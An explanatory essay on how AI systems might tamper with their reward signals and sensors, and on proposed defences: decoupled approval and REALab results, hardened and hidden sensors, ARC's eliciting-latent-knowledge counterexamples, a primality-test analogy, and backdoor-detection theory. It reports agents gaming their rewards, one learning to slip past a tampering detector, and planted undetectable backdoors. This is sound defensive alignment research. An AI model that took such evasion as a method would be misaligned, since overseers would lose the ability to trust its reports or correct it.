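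Normally the supervisor scores the action the agent has just taken, so if that action corrupts the score, training reinforces it. Scoring every proposed action before the agent carries it out would avoid this, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, which is its probabilities for choosing each action. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and the score changes only the probability of the action it asked about.

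A small example from the paper has two actions, working and tampering. The supervisor scores working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor enters at that step. Suppose the agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action the score is about | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |

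With ordinary approval, the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, tampering raises the average score of both actions by 5, so working still scores 1 point higher than tampering on average, as the supervisor intended.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Let k be the action asked about, δ(k) the supervisor's true score, c the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) the change to the network that would make k more likely. The average update is the average of (δ(k) + c) × g(k). Because the agent draws its two actions independently, c and k are independent, so the part due to tampering is the average of c times the average of g(k). The average of g(k) is zero, since making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering, even if the supervisor knows nothing about tampering.

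The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score, whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for a "self-aggrandizing" action, one that raises the score only for questions about itself. Suppose tampering adds 10 to questions about tampering and nothing to questions about working. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average score for tampering is 10p, compared with 1 for working. The agent will therefore learn to tamper less if p is below 10% and more if p is above it. This fits the suspicion of Uesato and colleagues that the method can still work if the agent rarely takes such actions, though they left the proof to others.

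Drawing the two actions separately also does not always keep them independent. Uesato and colleagues built a version for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and found that it could drift towards tampering. As training changes the policy, the agent often asks about tampering in the same periods in which it often tampers, so these questions coincide with inflated scores even though neither causes the other. Giving more weight to answers about rarely queried actions corrects this. In 100 runs of the small example from random starting values, the corrected method favoured working on more than 80% of the steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none with ordinary approval.

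Decoupled approval is also hard for the supervisor, who has to judge actions without seeing their results. In the vault example, nobody can understand the plans. A supervisor who relied on predicted footage would sincerely approve a plan if that footage was a convincing fake, and the score would be wrong even though nothing had corrupted it.

### The REALab experiments

To test the method, researchers needed a simulation in which an agent could interfere with its own feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional world with no separate reward channel. Feedback passes through registers, which are pairs of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can push or carry these blocks like any other object. Moving one block of a pair corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

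In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampered if the number written to a register and the number the agent read from it ever differed by more than 10. The approval scores came from a network that was trained beforehand on the true rewards and was not designed to penalize tampering.

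| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards delivered directly | 6% | 14.8 |

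The agent in the last row gains nothing by moving the blocks, yet 6% of its episodes cross the threshold. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the registers working, and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. On that comparison, decoupled approval with policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, shows no tampering beyond the background rate.

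Most of the fall from 78% came from approval itself rather than from decoupling. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when they came across a register on the way to an apple, but did not seek registers out. They also had a very well-informed supervisor, since the scoring network had learned from uncorrupted rewards. Comparing them with the standard agent therefore overstates the benefit of approval. In the fairer comparison, between ordinary and decoupled approval, decoupling cut tampering by 12 to 14 percentage points. The rates for these agents varied by less than 3% between the two training runs.

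The detector caught all the tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen in training. But when Uesato and colleagues made the detector's output part of the reward and ended any episode in which it flagged tampering, the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These early results come from one simulated world, and mainly from one task. They are encouraging in one respect, because the method worked even though the corruption in REALab doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption behind the proof. But the approval scores were accurate by construction, so the experiments tested whether an agent would interfere with the delivery of accurate scores, not whether a supervisor could produce them.

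### Hardening the sensors

An owner can also try to make tampering physically difficult. Kumar and colleagues point out that robotics laboratories already do this by keeping a robot's work area apart from the machines that calculate its reward. The owner of a coding model can likewise move the tests out of its reach. Isolation gets harder when the task involves the measuring instrument, as it does for an assistant that has to talk to the person who rates it.

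Independent checks can be expensive too. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and finds subtle ways to overstate its profits. The owners could expose the fraud by regularly selling everything for cash, since assets recorded at $1 million might sell for $10. But frequent liquidation would cost so much that the firm avoids it, and the owners lose a great deal before they discover the fraud.

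The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests that owners could install many redundant sensors, study how someone might compromise them, and hire people to try. The aim is to make tampering harder than the task, so that genuine successes outnumber fakes on the vault's shortlist. ARC gives several reasons for optimism. Other AI systems could help design and attack the sensors. The sensors only need to let a judge decide whether a particular record might be the result of tampering, not prove that everything is fine, and the judge can reject any record with oddities that could have been avoided. Many of the frightening plans also involve building a separate agent to do the tampering, which close supervision of the planner's actions might catch.

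ARC also has two objections. One is that a predictor may learn to forecast the records of sensor readings rather than what the sensors detect. Every sensor reading is stored in a dataset on a computer. In training, the light reaching the lens, the signal in the cable and the dataset entry always agree, so the data doesn't determine which one the predictor will forecast in a new situation. If it forecasts the entry, a plan that takes over the computer and rewrites the records gets a perfect score, no matter how many sensors there are or how well the owner protects them. The vault's predictor would correctly forecast a thousand matching images of a diamond, whether or not the diamond was still there.

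Christiano and colleagues' other objection is that hardening leaves the motive to tamper in place, so safety depends on the defenders staying physically stronger. ARC describes this as a vague unease that careful study of the actual risks might dispel, so it carries less weight than the objection about datasets. It still fairly describes what the owner would be relying on.

Cryptography offers a stronger form of hardening. Suppose the diamond contains a small tag, powered by the light in the room, that holds a secret key. A laser sends the tag a fresh random challenge many times a second. The tag flashes back a reply that proves it holds the key without revealing it, and a high-speed camera records the reply. Replaying yesterday's footage would no longer work, because it contains replies to yesterday's challenges. A thief would have to extract the key or relay the challenges to the stolen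 tag, and do so in the gap between two frames.

Such a tag could be very hard to fake, but its response doesn't prove that the diamond is still attached. The owner still has to prevent anyone from separating the two, perhaps with hardware that erases the key when it detects interference, and that hardware needs trustworthy sensors of its own. Digital signatures can similarly protect readings on their way to the dataset, but not from somebody who controls the computer that checks the signatures. It is unclear what the owner would tag if the goal were to keep people safe and well.

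### Held-out sensors

The owner could hide some sensors from the planner instead of strengthening them. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes training the predictor on every sensor but showing the planner only the predictions for some of them. The planner then has a reason to fake only the visible sensors, and no reason to be subtle about it. Before carrying out a plan, the owner compares the predictions for the visible and held-out sensors. If the visible cameras are predicted to show a diamond but a held-out camera is predicted to show an empty pedestal, the plan involves tampering.

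A reader's comment on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that hidden cameras become less effective at exposing tampering as the owner adds visible ones. A plan can fake the feed of a single visible camera and leave the hidden ones alone, but if there is a grid of visible cameras, it may be easier to put a counterfeit diamond on the pedestal, which would look real on the hidden cameras too. The comment recommends holding out an entire kind of measurement. For example, testing how well the stone conducts heat could expose a glass replica that looks real on every camera.

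Held-out sensors also lose some of their value once the owner acts on them. If the owner discards each plan that fails the comparison and tells the planner to continue, the search ends with a plan that passes both checks. If 1 fake in 100 also passes the held-out sensors, the vault's planner still finds ten fakes for each genuine plan. Redesigning the system until the alarms stop has the same effect, because it selects for designs whose fakes pass. The comparison is most trustworthy when the owner stops altogether after a plan fails it.

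Another version uses the extra sensors to improve the labels. The predictor never has to forecast the held-out readings, but people see them before answering the training questions, so they catch some fakes they would otherwise miss. The Alignment Research Center replies that a reporter trained on those answers could become a better human simulator. It would work out what all the sensors will show and then output what a person would conclude from the full set, which need not take much more computation than before. Keeping the sensors secret may not prevent this, because the predictor might have information about where they are or about the owner's past behaviour. Where it is unsure whether there is a sensor, it can work out what one there would show. This simulator would still report that the diamond is safe whenever a plan fooled all the sensors.

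The owner could also use imaginary sensors. Under one proposal, the owner would place real sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then query the model about many sensors that don't exist. ARC objects that the training data only includes descriptions of installed sensors, so the model might treat the description of a missing one as a false entry in the dataset and predict accordingly. Even if the model predicted what the sensor would have read had it been installed, that might not help, because if the AI system would have found and corrupted the sensor, the corrupted reading is the correct prediction.

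Experiments run after the event have similar problems. A tamperer who controls the instruments can falsify the results, and an AI system asked to design an experiment that reveals tampering may design one that does the tampering itself. The owner might therefore measure how few steps it takes to produce suspicious evidence, assuming that exposing an existing fake takes fewer steps than creating a new one. ARC imagines tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to undo. A fake that took 200 steps can be undone in 10, so it looks suspicious. One that took 2,100 steps needs 200 to undo, which is more than a simple new attempt would take, so the most heavily corrupted vault could look the least suspicious.

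Looking for near misses might also help, but it can fail. The approach assumes that a plan that fakes footage of a diamond is very close to one that fakes footage of something absurd, which people would recognise as tampering. In ARC's counterexample, a machine first commits itself to its next 50,000 actions by installing a device that cuts its power if it deviates. Changing any one of those actions shuts the machine down instead of producing a visible fake, so no plan close to the successful one would expose the tampering.

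These counterexamples require very different amounts of skill from the tamperer. A large network could plausibly act as a reporter that simulates a person with more cameras. Corrupting every instrument that an investigator might later use is far harder, so an owner who forces a tamperer to do that gains considerable protection, at least while the tamperer can't do it.

### Tampering that nobody could do by accident

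The Alignment Research Center also describes a more modest goal for hardening sensors. It may be impossible to build sensors that a powerful AI system can't corrupt, but much easier to build sensors that randomly chosen actions will almost never corrupt. A planner that searched blindly would then rarely find actions that fake the sensor readings.

Capable planners, however, use some method of proposing sensible plans rather than searching blindly, and anything that makes competent plans more likely also makes competent tampering more likely. The hope is that good sensors would still be fooled only if the proposer was specifically trying to fool them. In that case, the proposer's computation might differ between plans that aim to guard the diamond and plans that aim to fake the footage, and a monitor could use that difference even if the predictor contained no sign of it.

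ARC regards that last step as the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast good footage without distinguishing the ways it comes about, a proposer might also suggest successful plans without distinguishing how they succeed, but ARC doesn't think the second automatically follows from the first.

Accidental tampering can also only be so unlikely, because random search could in principle find the fairly simple plan "build another agent and have it corrupt the sensors". ARC does not think this ruins the approach, because the new agent would still have to corrupt the sensors deliberately, and a method that could recognise deliberate tampering in the original planner might also recognise it in the new agent.

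## Could an accurate predictor be unable to separate the two?

Better labels and extra cameras both fail against a tamperer who can fool every judge and instrument. The owner's remaining hope is to use the latent knowledge inside the predictor. In 2022 Paul Christiano questioned that hope in a post for the Alignment Research Center, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* He asked what it would look like if a predictor forecast the sensor readings accurately, but no efficient procedure could determine whether a forecast depended on tampering. His best example comes from number theory.

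### The Fermat test

A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided only by 1 and itself. Trying every possible divisor of a 300-digit number could take around 10<sup>150</sup> divisions, so computers use faster tests. In the Fermat test for a number n, the computer picks a random whole number a below n, called the base, and finds the remainder when dividing a<sup>n</sup> by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. With repeated squaring, finding the remainder takes fewer than 2,000 multiplications for a 300-digit number.

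Every prime passes with every base, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 2<sup>15</sup> is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2 on division by 15, so 15 fails with base 2. 15 passes with base 4, but trying a second random base removes most such errors.

A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass with every base. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p does not divide a, then a<sup>p−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. So a<sup>2</sup> leaves 1 on division by 3, a<sup>10</sup> leaves 1 on division by 11, and a<sup>16</sup> leaves 1 on division by 17. The exponents 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, so a<sup>560</sup> leaves 1 in all three cases, and a<sup>561</sup> leaves the same remainder as a. (If one of the primes does divide a, then a and a<sup>561</sup> both leave 0 on division by that prime.) Since 3,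 11 and 17 all divide a<sup>561</sup> − a, so does their product, 561.

A number n passes with every base exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. The condition on repeated factors is needed to exclude numbers like 9. Its only prime factor is 3, and 2 divides 8, but 9 fails with base 2 because 2<sup>9</sup> leaves a remainder of 8 on division by 9, not 2. A prime satisfies the rule trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 satisfies it only because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors 3, 11 and 17, all happen to divide 560.

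These coincidences are rare. The numbers below 100,000 that pass with every base are 9,592 primes and 16 Carmichael numbers, so 99.8% of them are prime. Someone who sampled numbers at random would reasonably treat the test as a definition of "prime".

Suppose that person asks a computer for a prime above 2 that is one more than a cube. The computer tries 9, 28, 65 and so on, and the first number to pass with every base is 1,729, which is 7 × 13 × 19. The only other one below 100,000 is 46,657, which is also composite. No such prime exists, because x<sup>3</sup> + 1 always equals (x + 1)(x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1). Christiano needs only a weaker condition, which is that some extra property is rare among primes and common among composite numbers.

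### From numbers to plans

Each part of the example corresponds to a part of the vault.

| Searching for a prime | Guarding the diamond |
|---|---|
| A candidate number | A candidate plan |
| Running the Fermat test on the number | Running the predictor on the plan |
| The number passes | The forecast shows a diamond on its pedestal |
| The number is prime | The diamond is there |
| The number is a Carmichael number | The plan fakes the footage |
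| The extra property, such as being one more than a cube | Whatever makes a plan easy enough to find and carry out |
| A stronger primality test | A discriminator |

The predictor in this comparison makes no mistakes. A program that runs the Fermat test on 561 correctly predicts that 561 will pass. The program's owner introduced the idea of a prime to explain why so many numbers pass, much as people use the idea of a diamond to explain why footage from different cameras agrees. The prediction becomes a problem when the owner uses it to choose among candidates, because it doesn't distinguish numbers that pass because they are prime from numbers like 561 that pass by coincidence.

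The comparison also assumes that primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test through different mechanisms, and in 2022 Christiano had no formal definition of a mechanism. Ramana Kumar clarified in a comment that the question is about particular inputs, namely whether a program can output 1 on two of them for different reasons when no efficient procedure can tell whether the reasons are the same.

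Another comment under the post suggests a definition of "reason". Suppose a program outputs 1 on at least a tenth of its inputs, and we can show this by arguing that a tenth of the inputs have some property and that every input with that property gives the output 1. If no equally simple argument works without the property, then when the program outputs 1, the property is usually the reason. The Fermat test fits this description. Roughly one in 11.5 numbers near 100,000 is prime, and the commenter knew of no way to show that the test passes about that often without first showing how common primes are.

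Primes and Carmichael numbers arguably share a mechanism, since a single rule about p − 1 and n − 1 covers both. Christiano took this possibility seriously, and one of his plans was to look for a precise sense in which tampering and success involve distinct mechanisms but primes and Carmichael numbers don't. If he found one, the example would be weak evidence about sensors.

### How a stronger test exposes 561

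Mathematicians do have an efficient discriminator for this case. The Miller-Rabin test starts from a power that leaves a remainder of 1, then repeatedly halves the exponent and looks at the earlier results. With base 2, the calculation for 561 goes like this:

| Power | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>560</sup> | 1 |
| 2<sup>280</sup> | 1 |
| 2<sup>140</sup> | 67 |

The number 67 shows that 561 is not prime. Its square is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. A prime n allows only two such roots, 1 and −1 (where −1 means n − 1). If x<sup>2</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1), and because n is prime it must divide one of the two factors. When x is 67, the factors are 66 and 68. The primes 3 and 11 divide 66, and 17 divides 68, so 561 divides the product without dividing either factor. Only 10 of the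 560 possible bases fail to show in this way that 561 is composite.

The 67 that shows 561 is composite may even appear while a computer runs the ordinary Fermat test. One standard way to calculate 2<sup>561</sup> builds up the exponent through 35, 70, 140 and 280, and produces 67 as an intermediate result. A monitor could watch for any number other than 1 or −1 whose square is 1. Another standard way multiplies together 2<sup>1</sup>, 2<sup>16</sup>, 2<sup>32</sup> and 2<sup>512</sup>, and nothing in that calculation squares to 1. The two programs are equally accurate, but with the second the monitor has to do further arithmetic to find the evidence. With either program, someone who knew nothing about square roots of 1 would have no reason to single out 67.

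### Three claims about discriminators

Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, separates the existence of a discriminator from the ability to produce one. Christiano's reply adds a weaker version of the second idea, which makes three claims in all:

- **Existence:** some efficient procedure takes an input and identifies the mechanism that the model uses on it.
- **Construction from the model:** an efficient algorithm takes the model itself and outputs such a procedure.
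- **Construction with advice:** the algorithm also receives some extra information, which is no harder to learn than the model was.

For primes, the existence claim is true, since Miller-Rabin works. But as Benton points out, nobody knew a general method that would take the Fermat test and produce Miller-Rabin or any other good test, and the vault's owner needs such a method.

Christiano thinks it is implausible that a way to separate the two could be constructed from the model alone, because somebody could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code no longer shows how it works, and no general algorithm could be expected to unscramble it. He does not think this rules out the approach, because finding the key to the scrambling should be no harder than finding the scrambled program. If gradient descent can find the program, it can also find the key, which can then serve as the advice. This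 is why he sets the limit on advice by comparison with the model. An owner who has the resources to train the predictor can also run a second search of similar difficulty, but perhaps not one a million times harder.

Christiano wanted a program that outputs a correct primality test when given three inputs: the Fermat test, an explanation of why it usually passes, and advice shorter than the other two combined. The advice might be to randomise certain parts of the Fermat test. He thought this most plausible for a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces the base a with a + X, where X is just a symbol.

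When n is prime, (a + X)<sup>n</sup> reduces to a + X<sup>n</sup>, because n divides all the coefficients in between. With n = 5 and a = 1, those coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5. With n = 561, the coefficient of X<sup>3</sup> is 29,269,240, which is not a multiple of 561. Writing out every term would take far too long for a large n, so the test treats X<sup>r</sup> as 1 for some small r, which leaves at most r terms. A composite number is still very likely to fail.

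Even a short piece of advice might be hard to learn. The stronger tests are more complicated than Fermat's, and gradient descent could find one of two equally short programs much more easily than the other. Christiano also notes that people knew the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a robust one in the 1970s, so an automatic method would have to recover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which he called a tall order. The problem was probably easier than the delay suggests, though, since there was little demand for testing enormous numbers before computers.

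Reliably labelled examples are also easier to get for numbers than for the vault. Anyone can multiply primes to make composite numbers, including Carmichael numbers, so the only remaining difficulty is learning the right test. The vault's owner has no comparable supply of flawless fakes with reliable labels.

### How plausible is a general guarantee?

In 2022 ARC's preferred plan rested on a conjecture that an efficient procedure can distinguish any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three steps: formalising explanations, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case happens because of a given explanation. The conjecture concerns the last step. The post described finding explanations as the main technical risk and gave some intuition for why checking should be possible.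 Christiano's later post examines what would happen if checking isn't possible.

The conjecture has some intuitive support, because it would be strange for a program to contain a structure that affects its output but leaves no detectable trace. Christiano weakens this intuition with examples in which a calculation shows that something exists without showing what it is. The Miller-Rabin test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Another example matches workers to an equal number of jobs, using a grid with a row for each worker and a column for each job. Each entry is a random number if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise. The determinant of the grid adds and subtracts one product for each way of assigning every worker to a different job. If it isn't zero, a complete assignment must exist, but the determinant doesn't show which worker gets which job.

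In these examples the hidden structure stays implicit, but there is still an efficient way to tell whether it is present. Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms without an efficient discriminator. He counted this as only weak evidence for the conjecture, because counterexamples are hard to find, particularly when nobody can state the theorem precisely, and because a defender could always redraw the boundary between mechanisms to exclude an awkward case. The conjecture also covers every program, so it would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks. Claims this general usually turn out to be false, and cryptography, which deliberately makes information hard to extract, is an obvious place to look for a counterexample.

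In 2022, Christiano gave "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The other 80% includes the possibility that the conjecture fails because of some odd mathematical function while every realistic case of tampering remains easy to identify, so it is not his estimate of the chance that tampering is undetectable. Benton suspected that discriminators don't exist in general, but he expected, or at least preferred to work on the assumption, that they exist for tampering. He was unsure which feature of tampering would explain the difference.

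### A lack of capability?

One reader objected that the Fermat example shows a lack of capability and has nothing to do with alignment. Suppose thieves can corrupt cameras by "etheric interference", an invented effect that leaves no trace in the training data. No AI system could learn about it from those data. The owner would fix this with ordinary engineering, by catching the thieves, adding the new cases to the data and training again. The reader added that an AI system could hardly tamper by a method it did not know. If it tampered by chance, its random actions would probably cause many other side effects that people would notice.

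Christiano replied that etheric interference did not worry him either. A predictor that has never learned about the effect forecasts an empty pedestal for a plan that uses it, so the planner has no reason to choose that plan. The Fermat case is different because the predictor runs the same test on a Carmichael number as on a prime and correctly predicts a pass. A planner can then try random candidates until one passes. In the vault, the predictor may have learned enough physics to forecast convincing footage from a plan that nobody has tried, yet contain nothing that distinguishes the plan from a genuine success.

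The reader then restated the worry as a planner searching against a completely opaque test that approves both honest plans and tampering. In that case, the reader said, the only solution is to add something that can tell the two apart, which is a tautology. The reader linked to the Gooder Regulator Theorem. According to *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the theorem concerns the information a system must retain to act optimally.

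Christiano mostly accepted the restatement, describing the test as "something like an obfuscated physics simulation", which predicts whether things will look good but whose workings nobody can follow. He thought there was still something to investigate. Researchers could look for more examples and ask whether tampering resembles them. They could try to learn the stronger test automatically for primes, where they have clean data. Or they could fall back on sensors that are hard to corrupt by accident.

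The reader's last point is the most persuasive in the exchange. A physics simulation works out a sequence of events, so one that correctly forecast a theft should contain a stage at which the thief lifts the diamond. Good enough interpretability tools could then find that stage. A predictor that resembled the Fermat test would have to be stranger, perhaps a set of specialised shortcuts that gets the footage right without ever separating the two histories. The reader suspected that no such predictor could exist for complicated real situations, and that this might be provable. Christiano agreed that such a model sounded bizarre and that it should be possible to settle whether one could exist.

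Calling the problem a lack of capability does not make it easier to solve. Training the predictor to forecast better would not help, since its forecasts are already right. Training it on fakes would require someone to recognise them first, which the owner cannot do.

### What would fail along with it

If no efficient procedure could distinguish tampered outcomes from genuine ones, several well-known approaches to alignment would all fail, because they try to find or reward such a procedure.

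If no efficient program could report honestly, gradient descent could not produce an honest reporter, however low a loss the training objective gave to honest answers. Similarly, rewarding a model for recognising primes would not teach it to do so if no efficient primality test existed.

Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs, would face the same obstacle. It can help when a discriminator exists but no training objective would lead to it, because researchers can read the relevant information directly from the model. If no efficient procedure separates the mechanisms, even a complete description of how the model works will not give the owner such a procedure.

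Debate and amplification would fail less directly. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge; in amplification, people answer hard questions with help from many AI assistants. Both methods need hypotheses about the world that people with this AI help can understand. If the most accurate hypotheses are opaque predictors, a developer must either use one and face the original problem again, or accept a less accurate hypothesis. Christiano notes that these methods might then produce less capable systems rather than ones that tamper. This is safer in itself, but a developer who accepts it could lose to competitors who don't, and he thinks a large enough disadvantage could be catastrophic without coordination.

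Recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems, has a better chance. It could work if people and their assistants hardened the sensors against an attacker with an opaque predictor. Christiano finds this very plausible, but it depends on facts about the world that we can't learn from theory.

Some researchers hope instead that training will give AI systems harmless habits or good values. Christiano replies that if searching for plans with a predictor is an effective way to make decisions, developers will either build systems that search this way explicitly or train networks that learn to do it internally. Either way, the planner can select plans that lead to tampered outcomes. This reply is weaker if capable systems don't need that kind of search.

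These conclusions follow if there is no discriminator for tampering, but the failure of the general conjecture is not enough to establish them. In the comments, Christiano described separating mechanisms as a subproblem of ARC's approach at the time, and said that someone might elicit latent knowledge without solving it. An honest reporter has to recognise tampering, but it doesn't need a method that works for every pair of mechanisms in mathematics. Christiano also thought that, even in fairly pessimistic worlds, these difficulties might remain manageable for a long time, possibly until AI systems were well beyond human ability.

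### Tampering without "knowing" it

In the worst case, an AI system corrupts its sensors without representing the difference between doing so and succeeding. People would naturally say that the system does not know what it is doing. It could not answer a question about the diamond even if its designers had made it completely honest.

Christiano is unwilling to exclude this case from alignment failures because nothing is being concealed. While "knowledge" has no clear definition, people could excuse any failure they did not understand by saying that the system did not know. He would accept that excuse in some cases, such as an AI system starting a nuclear war in the same way that a similarly competent human would. But a system that found creative and effective ways to disempower humanity would be just as dangerous whether or not people called it an alignment failure.

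Christiano also thinks the strangeness of the situation might point to a solution. Researchers could define knowledge so that the dangerous systems count as having it, design methods that detect any tampering a system knows about, and then verify that the system understands its situation well enough for those methods to apply. One candidate definition requires a mechanical understanding of how events lead to one another. He suggests that the Fermat example may be possible only because being prime is more like a raw fact than a process with parts. A theft, by contrast, involves a thief, a route and a moment when the pedestal becomes empty. Another definition ties knowledge to the ability to answer questions about the world, so researchers could watch for signs that answering was becoming harder.

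How a system generates its plans might also reveal more than its forecasts do. Christiano says that the primality example does not easily carry over to a system that proposes candidates, and a formula for making Carmichael numbers shows why. If 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number, and k = 1 gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. A program using this formula would be easy to identify, because it would contain the factors before it produced the number. A program that guessed at random would contain no such evidence, but it would very rarely find Carmichael numbers. Neither program is both good at producing fakes and hard to tell from an honest one, though this example doesn't rule out a program that is both.

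### Is the request incoherent?

Another reader questioned why a human could separate good outcomes from bad ones if an AI system can't do so even in principle. If neither can, the human may be asking for something incoherent, in which case the designer should look for a sensible substitute instead of trying to satisfy the request. The reader suggested linking the troublesome concept to several more concrete models of the world and averaging them cautiously, so that the result behaves as people expect in everyday cases. Benton makes the related point that without any discriminator, whether an AI system is aligned would be "undecidable in some sense".

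This fails as a general argument because a distinction can be precise, and easy to confirm afterwards, but impractical to draw in advance. For example, the difference between a prime and a Carmichael number would be precise even if nobody had an efficient test for it. Dividing by every smaller number above 1 would always give the right answer, but would take far too long for large numbers. A hint can make the check trivial, since anyone told to try 3 can confirm that 561 is composite.

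The owner of the vault is in a similar position. Whether the diamond is gone is a clear question, and a buyer who receives an empty box will eventually learn the answer. But the planner needs the answer earlier, while it is choosing among millions of forecasts. People may be no better than the predictor at judging those forecasts, but their wish to keep the diamond is still coherent.

The reply is stronger when the human concept no longer clearly applies. If a plan replaced people with lifelike automata that might or might not have feelings, the owner might have no settled view about whether the plan had achieved the goal. More computation would not resolve that question, and a cautious substitute of the kind the reader describes would be reasonable. In the case of a stolen diamond, the substitute would have to work from forecasts that look identical for fake and genuine successes, so it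 would either accept both or reject both.

The same reader made the more practical suggestion that a concept an arbitrary AI system might never learn could still be taught to a system people design from the beginning. For example, an owner who could choose between the two ways of calculating 2<sup>561</sup> would prefer the one that passes through 67. But the owner would already have to know what to look for to make that choice.

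## What has cryptography proved about hidden mechanisms?

Cryptographers study how to write programs that conceal how they work. Their results limit what a general method could find inside a predictor when its owner doesn't know what to look for. The clearest results concern backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost the same everywhere else.

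Suppose the vault's owner buys an evaluator that outputs 1 for a safe plan and 0 for a dangerous one. The seller has altered it so that one disastrous plan gets a 1 instead of a 0. The owner sees a 1, as he does for thousands of safe plans, and has to decide whether the model's normal mechanism or the planted one produced it. This closely resembles tampering, but it needs no definition of "mechanism" or "knowledge", because the planted mechanism is at work exactly when the output differs from the original model's.

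### The game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game between an attacker and a defender. They fix a class of functions, such as all decision trees below a certain size, each of which takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. The game then has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
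2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and the chance that it differs on a random input can be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the function's complete description (for a neural network, all its weights) and can draw random inputs labelled by that function, but it never sees the other function. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

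The game supplies a specific input because finding a backdoor without one can be infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect, in some cases even with full access to the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the full-access result to a large class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The vault's owner has a particular plan to evaluate, so he needs only the easier kind of detection, which is checking a given input.

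The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that disagree on one input and use either one as the original and the other as the backdoored version, and the defender would have no way to tell the two cases apart.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that outputs 1 only on the trigger, and a "backdoored" version that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input. The defender could only guess whether the function was backdoored, even though the class is very simple.

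### How rare the backdoor must be

If the defender has unlimited computation, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, alarms that sound above some temperature threshold have VC dimension 1. A single reading can be labelled "alarm" or "no alarm" by choosing the threshold, but any alarm that sounds at 20 degrees also sounds at 30. Alarms that sound between two limits have VC dimension 2. They can label two readings in every way, but any that sounds at 10 and 30 degrees also sounds at 20.

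Christiano and colleagues prove that a class is defendable with confidence approaching 1 exactly when ε is o(1/VC dimension), meaning that ε times the VC dimension shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer. For a class with VC dimension d, their proof puts the defender's best guaranteed win rate between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, and never below one half. With d = 1,000, the bounds are:

| Largest share of inputs the backdoor may change (ε) | A defender can guarantee at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
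|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

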